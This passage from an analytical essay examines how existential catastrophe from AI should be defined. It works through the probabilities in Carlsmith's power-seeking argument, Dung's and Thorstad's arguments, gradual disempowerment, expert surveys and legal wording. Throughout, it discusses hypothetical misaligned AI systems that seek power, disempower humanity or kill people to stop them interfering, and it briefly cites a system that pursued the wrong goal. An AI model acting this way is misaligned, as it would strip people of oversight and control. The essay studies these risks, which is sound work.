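| This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe | Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The whole calculation is

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

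which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. If we lower the last premise to 50% and leave the rest alone, the total falls to 2.7%. The probability of an existential catastrophe has nearly halved, but the probability of permanent disempowerment is still 5.4%, because nothing in our forecast of what AI systems will do has changed.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, in a note that revises only the total. If he still gave the last premise 95%, a total of 10% would imply a 10.5% chance of permanent disempowerment, and lowering the last premise to 50% would reduce the total to 5.3%. He warns readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. When he used low and high estimates in the original calculation, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, so doubts about the last premise affect the total less than doubts about the other premises combined.

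Giving the last premise a probability of 50% is different from expecting disempowerment to destroy half the value of the future. Suppose you think the AI rulers are equally likely to build a future as good as ours would have been or a worthless one. If an existential catastrophe is a drastic loss of *actual* value, you should give the premise 50%. If it is a loss of more than 90% of *expected* value, the premise is false, because you expect to lose only half, and the argument's overall probability of catastrophe drops to zero. Carlsmith discusses this ambiguity in a footnote and leaves it open. He would like the probability to express something like our chance of being confident in the premise after six months of thought.

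He also invites readers to use their own definition of existential catastrophe, which changes what the last premise claims. The 60% in the last row is invented.

| Reader's definition | What the last premise adds | Its probability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss of control by nearly all humans | Nothing | 100% | 5.4% |
| Drastic loss of value | The disempowerment is bad enough | 95% | 5.1% |
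| Extinction | Everybody dies | 60% | 3.2% |

Carlsmith remarks that the probability of permanent disempowerment seems less ambiguous than the others, which is a good reason to report it separately, as his six-premise argument allows. His appendix does not report it separately, because it compresses the six premises into three. The last of these says that misaligned systems will disempower humans "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe", and he gives it 20%. A reader who thinks disempowerment is likely but not very bad cannot tell how to adjust the 20%, because it combines how likely disempowerment is with whether it would be a catastrophe.

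### Carlsmith's defence of the last premise

Carlsmith says he hasn't thought very much about the last premise, and he defends it only briefly. He recognises that someone could reject it if they were optimistic about the future that misaligned systems would create. They might expect very intelligent systems to converge on good goals, which he thinks we shouldn't count on. They might also expect the systems to be conscious, to enjoy their lives, to get what they want, or to share some of our values. He doesn't discuss these possibilities further, although they are the ones that would undermine the premise, so his 95% reflects his judgment more than an argument.

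The premise is more plausible within the argument than alone, because it assumes that the first five premises are true. By that point, AI systems have sought power in ways nobody intended, done damage that Carlsmith compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and then disempowered nearly everyone. Systems that behaved like this are less likely than most to look after people well, but they still could. Carlsmith notes that developers might remove a system's tendency to harm people directly without removing its tendency to seek power, and that a system might gain most of its power peacefully, by selling people things they want. The comfortable humans could live under such a system.

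He also restricts the premise to *unintentional* disempowerment. He thinks that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, particularly if they are conscious and cooperative, but that we should choose it knowingly. He says his point is that we shouldn't lose control before we are mature enough to understand the options, not that humans have some deep right to power over the systems they build.

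This is a good reason to avoid unintentional disempowerment, but it is less clear how it supports a premise about how much value we would lose. Two worlds could have identical AI rulers and identical futures, even though humanity chose the rulers after a century of careful debate in one and the rulers seized power in the other. If we judge only by the value of what follows, the two worlds are equally good. The missing choice could still matter as evidence, since people who debated for a century would probably have found out whether the rulers were any good. If we instead value the choice for its own sake, we would have to show that it is worth most of the value of the future.

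*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adapts Carlsmith's argument and, like him, separates disempowerment from existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's last premise is about the specific disempowerment in his argument, a hostile takeover, but the review's version is that permanent human disempowerment will constitute an existential catastrophe. If this is read as a general claim, it also covers willing handovers and kind rulers, so it is considerably harder to defend.

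### What Thorstad's objections add

Thorstad mentions three ways to deny the Catastrophe premise. We could hold that creating additional people doesn't make the world better, that our descendants might suffer, or that the posthumans who replaced us might be wiser and more numerous than we are. He presents all three as reasons to think that a future *without humanity* would not be catastrophic. But the premise is about disempowerment, which people can survive. If they do, the posthumans would govern us rather than replace us, and we would also have to ask how well they governed.

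Thorstad objects mainly to the earlier premises. He points out that a system that valued humans' drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but we wouldn't expect it to disempower anybody. To do that, a system would need to be much more seriously misaligned, for example by caring far too little about whether humans lose power. Nearly everyone finds money useful, but very few of us rob banks, because we also care about other people and the law. Thorstad argues that the usual evidence, such as a system that kept collecting keys when it should have been opening chests, doesn't show that developers will build anything so badly misaligned.

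If Thorstad is right, disempowerment is less likely. But the same reasoning makes the value premise more likely to be true if disempowerment happens, because only the worst systems would disempower us. The tea-loving system would have made a perfectly good ruler, but on his account it is the sort that would never take over. An important exception is a system that cares a great deal about human welfare and hardly at all about human self-government. It would be badly misaligned by Thorstad's standard, because it would see far too little wrong with disempowering us, yet it might produce exactly the world of the comfortable humans.

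### Dung's five premises

Dung's 2024 argument concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. It has five premises:

1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity is capable of this, somebody will build such AI by 2100.
3. If somebody builds it, some of the AI with this capability will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some misaligned AI with this capability will try to disempower humanity.
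5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

Dung uses "capable" to mean that the AI would succeed if it tried, so the fifth premise is true almost by definition. He supports the other premises with arguments about technology and incentives. He expects AI to keep improving as developers use more computing power. He also expects many companies and states to build powerful systems, and thinks one misaligned system would be enough to disempower humanity. Finally, he argues that disempowering us would help a system achieve almost any goal, because we could no longer interfere with it.

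None of the five premises is a value judgment. Even "misaligned" only means that a system isn't trying to do what its designers want. The argument is valid, and it contains no equivocation, because Dung doesn't conclude that the outcome is an existential catastrophe. But accepting all five premises doesn't yet give someone a reason to think the outcome is bad.

Dung discusses value after completing the argument. He writes that about eight billion people would die or suffer another very serious harm, and that people who might have led flourishing lives would either never be born or be powerless. He adds that destroying humanity's future potential may be much worse than eight billion deaths if the future would otherwise have contained a very large number of lives and those lives have significant value.

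He expects the outcome to be so bad mainly because he expects extinction. He thinks an AI system would have a use for the resources that people need to live, and that killing everybody would be a simple way to stop them interfering. He also finds it hard to see why a system that didn't need human labour would keep people alive. From this he infers that, if his argument is sound, misaligned AI is one of the most likely causes of death for children born today. The inference relies on his view about extinction as well as on the five premises, because all five could be true in a world where those children lived to 150 under AI rule.

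We can make the missing step explicit. Let $e$ be the probability that everybody dies if AI permanently disempowers humanity, and let $s$ be the probability that the outcome is an existential catastrophe if people survive. If extinction always counts, the probability that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe is

$$e + (1 - e)\,s$$

If $e$ is 80%, the formula gives 90% when $s$ is 50% and 80% when $s$ is zero. So for a reader who agrees with Dung about extinction, the case of the comfortable humans makes little difference. If $e$ is 30%, the same two values of $s$ give 65% and 30%, so the verdict depends heavily on how bad it would be to live under AI rule. The formula also gives too high a figure for an impartial judge who thinks that flourishing AI successors might make up for our extinction.

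### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the gradual loss of influence they describe could end in "a permanent disempowerment of humanity and an irrecoverable loss of potential", and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

Whether disempowerment entails a loss of humanity's potential depends on what "potential" means. If it means humanity's ability to direct its own future, disempowerment is itself the loss of potential, and no further argument is needed. If it means how good the future could be, the loss is a further claim. The paper's points about how much economies and governments depend on human labour concern people's influence, so they don't establish that claim.

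Carlsmith can cite the character of the rulers as a reason to expect the resulting world to be bad, because his argument has already established that they are misaligned and have sought power. Kulveit and colleagues can't do this as easily, because their scenario doesn't require any AI system to seek power, so they need some other reason.

One such reason is that people without influence may end up poor. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a co-author compares our future to that of monkeys who own a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for their interests. But other humans care only about their own growth and security, and they get richer much faster. Eventually even the monkeys with index funds have to sell the forest, and then they go broke paying rent. These monkeys suffer what the paper calls absolute disempowerment. If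 their funds had grown faster than the rent, they would have been merely powerless, like the comfortable humans, and the analogy would show only a loss of power.

In his review *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes further than the paper. He thinks humans would probably not survive the process for long, because the competing AI systems would often pursue crude goals such as making as much money as possible. He accepts that a future humans don't control could in principle be good for them and their values, but he thinks this would be very hard to arrange, and harder still if humans lost control by accident. He hasn't seen a plan for deliberately handing control to AI that he would expect to preserve much of value. Both his prediction of extinction and his judgment about what would replace us could support the step, though he asserts the judgment more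 than he argues for it.

A commenter on the review replied that gradual disempowerment is a problem but not an existential threat by itself. Suppose a billionaire took over the Earth and killed almost everyone except his ideological allies, while AI systems kept obeying him and he lived a very rich life as an upload. The commenter thought humanity's potential would then be "technically fulfilled". Another reader found this disgusting and thought such a world would be a terrible impoverishment of human diversity and values. The commenter answered that "human potential", strictly speaking, does not depend on which values the surviving humans have, and that the concept of existential risk is workable only if it covers outcomes that conflict with everyone's instrumental goals.

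This last requirement is too strong. We would still call a plague that killed everyone an existential catastrophe, even if someone who wanted the human race to end didn't object to it. The billionaire case also differs from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the billionaire remains in charge. But it does show what follows if we read "potential" as capacity and require only that *some* human keeps it.

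Another commenter thinks human disempowerment is fine as long as a better and smarter system replaces human control. On this view, "potential" would have to mean value, whoever creates it. Both replies imply that humanity's potential might survive most people losing power, but in the first a human still gives the orders, while the second doesn't require that.

Critics can also question whether people would lose influence at all. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that the gradual accounts all assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This challenges the mechanism, and someone could accept or reject the challenge whatever they thought about the value premise. Thorstad similarly mentions that we might deny Catastrophe but attacks the case for power-seeking instead. The value premise has therefore received less attention than one might expect,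 given that the word "existential" depends on it.

### Three repairs

Someone whose argument stops at permanent disempowerment can repair it by defending the value premise. No other repair lets them say both that people might survive and that the outcome would still be about as bad as extinction. A narrow premise, such as "Permanent disempowerment by systems that have already done enormous damage would be an existential catastrophe", is far easier to defend than the same claim about permanent disempowerment in general. But with a narrower premise, they have to establish more in the earlier part of the argument, and the premise probably won't cover cases where people hand over power willingly.

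Anyone who defends the value premise also can't expect to convince people with forecasts alone. Readers who agree about everything that will happen may still disagree about population ethics, whether AI systems have good lives, or what humans would have done with the future. Carlsmith's format reduces this problem because readers who disagree with him about value can change the last probability and keep the rest.

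Another repair is to argue only for extinction. Vold and Harris mostly focus on extinction because it is the least controversial kind of existential risk, but it is harder to establish. In their reconstruction of the standard argument, an AI system might have a decisive advantage over us, we might be unable to control it, and it would be likely to adopt subgoals "inimical to human interests". They conclude that we could build systems that pose an existential threat. Many things are inimical to our interests without killing us all, so an argument for extinction needs another step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains why this step is difficult. People live in many places and in very different circumstances, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster, so the argument has to show why rescue, survival and adaptation would all fail.

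With this repair, the argument no longer covers outcomes that people survive, including the worst ones. If AI systems kept a few thousand people alive in permanent misery, a forecast of extinction would be wrong. The repair also doesn't entirely remove the dispute about value, since an impartial reader will still want to know what sort of beings come after us.

The remaining way to repair the argument is to stop calling permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe and argue that we should prevent it whatever we call it. Carlsmith's remarks about choosing our path on purpose would support this, and so would Sparrow's claim that even a friendly AI would be our master. It is foolish to give up control irrevocably without knowing what will follow, even if the result turns out to be good. Someone can accept this reasoning without deciding how good AI rule would be or accepting any particular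 definition of existential catastrophe.

With this repair, we can no longer use the argument to compare disempowerment with other dangers. Suppose one programme would reduce the chance of permanent disempowerment by 1 percentage point, and another with the same cost would reduce the chance of extinction in a pandemic by 0.3 points. If disempowerment is as bad as extinction, the AI programme does more than three times as much good. If disempowerment is only a fifth as bad, the AI programme is equivalent to reducing extinction risk by 0.2 points, so the pandemic programme is better. Someone deciding whether to work on superintelligence at all may not need to know how bad disempowerment is relative to extinction, but a foundation that can afford only one of the programmes does.

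## Choosing a wording for surveys, forecasts and laws

A foundation choosing between those two programmes would probably start by looking for published estimates of each risk. It would find many for AI, from surveys of researchers, panels of forecasters and individual experts. These experts were not all answering the same question, although people often lump their estimates together as "p(doom)", the probability of doom.

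### What a public definition has to do

Survey questions, forecasting questions and laws need a definition that readers can apply without further explanation. People with different values should be able to answer the same question, someone should be able to check whether the event happened, and the event should matter.

It is hard for one wording to do all of this. "The future goes terribly" captures what matters, but a believer in the total view and someone who cares only about people alive today would be forecasting different events. "No human is alive on 1 January 2101" avoids that disagreement, but it leaves out permanent tyranny, and if it came true, nobody would be left to check. A forecaster could instead count humanity as extinct once fewer than, say, 5,000 people remain, but then AI systems that kept 4,000 people alive in misery would count as having caused extinction.

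Narrow events are much easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which forecasters estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute could rule that this did not count because Anthropic had already released both.

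Such a ruling is impossible for permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people who fail to recover during a limited period may still recover later. The paper recommends studying intermediate steps that researchers can observe, such as how soon people notice dangerous behaviour and whether they can restore essential services after a disruption. But it distinguishes recovery within a set period from avoiding a permanent loss. For example, restoring power within a week does not show that anyone could regain control of a government.

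### Reasons for and against descriptive wording

A purely descriptive wording might have advantages, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest. It seems a natural choice for the public, and some scientific settings discourage evaluative language. Greaves replies that we can keep the concept evaluative and use it to decide which events deserve attention. Researchers can then study those events, such as a lock-in involving AI, in more neutral terms. Doctors already do this when they study tumours because cancer is bad for people but measure the tumours in neutral terms.

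Greaves is also unconvinced that a descriptive definition would help people with different values discuss the subject. It does seem better for surveys, though, because respondents can't discuss what they mean by "catastrophe" as two philosophers could. If they mean different things, their median answer mixes forecasts with moral views, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. Descriptive wording lets readers apply their own values to the result.

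Greaves also describes a middle course, in which we start from an evaluative definition and add descriptive conditions, or replace some of the evaluative language with them, to focus on the cases that seem most important. Her permanence condition, which excludes the short-lived sadist, is an example. She mentions that we could also require, for instance, that the catastrophe come from badly managed new technology. For disempowerment, such a definition might be "an event that permanently removes nearly all humans' influence over civilisation and destroys most of the expected value of the future". People could agree on whether an event met the first condition even if they disagreed about the second.

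Each added condition makes the definition more informative but also more complicated and usually narrower. A condition about technology, for example, would exclude an asteroid impact. The definition may also leave out the case someone fears most if they have different beliefs about which cases matter.

### The question AI Impacts asks

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its best-known question is how likely progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

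In October 2023, 1,321 researchers answered this question. Their median answer was 5%, their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by the commentator Hanania, gives a 25th percentile of 1% and a 75th percentile of 25%. About 10% of the 19,874 invitations led to a response, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less in the places it drew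 its list from.

The rise in the median from 5% to 10% is easier to interpret than most comparisons between surveys because the question stayed the same. Even within a single survey, answers vary with the version of the question. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the 2023 survey's finding that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version, put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Only 38% gave that high a chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, for which the survey offered human extinction as an example.

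This is surprising, since anyone who thinks severe disempowerment would be extremely bad should find an extremely bad outcome at least as likely as disempowerment. Perhaps some respondents don't think disempowerment would be extremely bad. The questions also differed in format. The one about "extremely bad" outcomes asked respondents to divide 100% among five kinds of outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have led them to give the worst one a lower probability.

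*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that framing can substantially change the results of expert surveys. Even two descriptive wordings can produce very different answers. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

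Another difficulty with the wording about disempowerment is that "similarly permanent and severe" can mean two things. Dead people have no power, so a similarly severe disempowerment could be one that takes away nearly all of people's power, or it could be one that is about as bad as extinction. The comfortable humans' disempowerment fits the first meaning, but whether it fits the second depends on the reader's values.

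Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 3% chance that AI kills everyone, a 2% chance that it rules over miserable humans, and a 10% chance that it rules over comfortable ones. She thinks the miserable outcome would be as bad as extinction but the comfortable one would not.

| What she takes the question to cover | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Extinction alone | 3% |
| Extinction, or anything about as bad | 3% + 2% = 5% |
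| Extinction, or losing nearly all power | 3% + 2% + 10% = 15% |

Her expectations are the same in every row. If half of a survey's respondents read the question one way and half the other, the median measures neither how likely they think a loss of control is nor how likely they think a disaster is.

### Counting deaths and damage

Some forecasting questions are worded in terms of deaths rather than "disempowerment". In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

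This threshold is easy to check, and people can agree on it whatever they think about population ethics. But it measures something different from permanent disempowerment. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would meet it even if the survivors rebuilt everything within a century, but a permanent takeover that killed no one would not.

The institute also used a lower threshold, asking about AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, but most such events would not come close to ending humanity's future.

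IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports on a panel of 272 experts, organised by MIT researchers, that judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each to have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. "Catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The situation of the comfortable humans would meet this definition, since they have lost democracy completely. But so would an expensive series of cyberattacks, so we can learn very little from the panel's results about whether AI will permanently disempower anyone.

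Fixed thresholds also change in significance over time. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* discusses a proposal that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses should count as a global catastrophe. The world economy had grown to about two and a half times its earlier size in twenty years, so a $10 trillion loss at the start of that period would have been about two and a half times as large a share of the economy. A definition meant to last for decades would do better to use a share of the population or the economy.

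### Why the estimates cannot be pooled

The table sorts some of these estimates by whether the comfortable humans would count.

| Would the comfortable humans count? | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Everybody dies because of smarter-than-human AI (Irving) | About 50% |
| No | Human extinction from AI within a decade (Hubinger) | More than 10% |
| No | Human extinction from AI this century (an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament) | About 3% |
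| Only if the takeover killed enough people | Over 10% of people die within five years in an AI-related catastrophe, by 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2% or 10%, depending on AI progress |
| Depends on the reading | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment (AI Impacts, 2024) | Median 10% |
| Yes | Permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans by 2070 (Carlsmith's original figures) | 5.4% |

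The first estimate comes from the AI researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. The second is from Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The tournament figure comes from IDM and doesn't show how much the participants disagreed. Kauk notes that the experts and the superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, differed by roughly a factor of ten.

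The average of the column would not be the probability of any event. Subtracting the tournament's 3% from AI Impacts' 10% does not give a 7% chance of disempowerment without extinction either, because the two figures come from different people and only the tournament set a date. Differences between people can easily outweigh differences in wording. AI Impacts' question also covers every future in which everybody dies, so a consistent person's answer to it must be at least as high as their estimate of extinction. Yet Irving's estimate for the narrower event is five times the researchers' median for the broader one.

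Survey results depend on who answers, even when the wording hardly changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of AI Impacts' question to the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median fell between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk from AI, which probably explains part of the result. The organisers had also added a bracketed remark about "unimpeded" AI and offered ranges instead of asking for a number.

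Estimates may also not be independent. Kauk gave AI Impacts' question to 241 large language models. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the models were probably repeating their training data, which may include the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to polls, experts or forecasters. Averaging the models' answers with the researchers' would partly count the same opinions twice.

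People have compared estimates of different things for years. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* ranked one survey's results about fourth highest out of roughly 15 estimates. The commenter noted that one estimate covered only AI systems working against humans and another covered only one type of alignment failure. The ranking therefore doesn't show who was more worried about the same thing.

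Headlines make such differences harder to see. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, refers to extinction, but the article quotes Christiano as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". IFLScience's headline changes "extinction or disempowerment" to destroying humanity, and its article calls the 5% median a mean, although the mean was more than three times as high. Summaries can also change the time frame. The *Los Angeles Times* article gives Hubinger's estimate for the next decade, but the summary above it changes this to "this decade", which ends about six years sooner.

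### The complaint that the terms are loaded

Some critics object to the terminology because it builds in values that many people don't share. In the comments under *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, for example, one reader complained that "humanity" and "future people" direct attention to humans and away from other beings that can feel. Another replied by quoting Ord's explanation that he uses "humanity" more broadly. The first reader was not satisfied, since many people never see that explanation and those who do may still picture humans, just as "mankind" could still suggest men when it was supposed to include women.

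The second reader then conceded part of the point and noted another ambiguity. "Humanity's potential" can mean the value that humans could *experience* or the value that they could *create*, which might include good lives for animals or AI systems. The comfortable humans have kept much of their potential to experience value but lost nearly all of their potential to create it, so the two meanings lead to opposite conclusions about whether they have lost their potential.

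The objection is particularly strong for surveys, because respondents see only the question, whereas readers of *The Precipice* know what Ord means. However, removing the evaluative words still leaves value judgments in place. The Forecasting Research Institute counts deaths and the MIT panel also counts damage to democracy, and each choice reflects a view about which losses matter. The best reply is to make the values explicit. The post that started the discussion similarly recommends that people writing about catastrophes of suffering describe a specific scenario or, if they use the general term, state which view of population ethics they are assuming.

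Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different criticism, that asking about extinction in this way encourages the idea that AI could cause it. The question doesn't force anyone to agree, since respondents could answer 0% and some did, but it does raise the subject. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open question. The two results are compatible, because someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else. AI Impacts measures how likely researchers think the outcome is when asked, not how much they think about it.

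### What changes when the definition is in a law

Vague wording in a survey question leads people to misread the results, but in a law it can make it impossible to know what is legal. Suppose a statute banned any AI project with more than a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, defined as the loss of most of the future's value. A court would have to decide how much unborn people matter and whether AI systems can have good lives. Developers couldn't know in advance how it would rule, because judges could disagree about these questions.

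A statute that defined existential catastrophe as human extinction would be much clearer than one that used an evaluative definition, but it would permit a project likely to put everyone permanently under a cruel AI regime. "Permanent loss of human control" would cover that regime, but also a future in which humans live comfortably without control. Legislators might well want to cover both, because a law can reasonably forbid people to take an irreversible step on everyone's behalf even if the result might be pleasant. They should then call it a loss of control, so that nobody mistakes the ban for a finding that the result would be as bad as extinction.

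A broad definition also affects what gets regulated. IDM reports that many frameworks for managing risk treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, which would normally make countermeasures compulsory. Under the MIT panel's definition, 18 kinds of AI risk would already exceed that threshold. Compulsory countermeasures may be justified for some of them, but a legislator who adopted the definition to prevent human disempowerment would also end up regulating many other risks.

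A law also has to take effect before the disaster, so courts cannwait to see whether a loss is permanent. It is more practical to regulate conditions that inspectors can observe, such as whether people can still switch a system off, replace it, and run the service without it. An inspector could test this once a year by having a city's staff run the water supply for a day without AI. Lawmakers could then use the definition of existential catastrophe to explain why the rule exists, without courts having to apply that definition.

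### Writing a definition

These steps work for any of the three purposes:

1. **Name the subject.** Specify whose loss counts: every human, nearly every human, or all sentient beings that began on Earth. "Nearly every human" brings in human tyrants unless the definition excludes them.
2. **Name the event.** Describe what happens, what causes it and by what date. "Loses control" needs an object, such as national governments or the settlement of space.
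3. **Define permanence.** Choose how unlikely recovery has to be, and who decides.
4. **Decide whether to include a value test.** If there is one, give the benchmark and the threshold. In a survey, make it a separate question.
5. **Rule on the borderline cases.** State whether the definition includes comfortable humans under AI rule, a willing handover, a human tyrant, and flourishing AI systems that outlive us.

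A survey that followed these steps might first ask for the chance that AI will have killed every human by 2100, and then for the chance that people will be alive in 2100 but permanently ruled by AI systems. The second question could come with the explanation "Count this as permanent if there is less than a 1% chance that any vote, strike, revolt or negotiation, or the AI systems' own choice, will ever return power to humans. Include cases in which people live well or agreed to the arrangement. Exclude cases in which a human ruler controls the AI systems." Finally, the survey might ask how likely it is that such an arrangement, if it came about, would be at least half as bad as the immediate end of all civilisation that began on Earth.

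The researcher in the earlier example would answer 3% to the first question and 12% to the second. If she thought only the miserable humans' situation was bad enough, she would answer one in six to the third. Her readers could then work out that she gives a 3% probability to extinction, 5% to an outcome at least half as bad as extinction, and 15% to a permanent loss of control.
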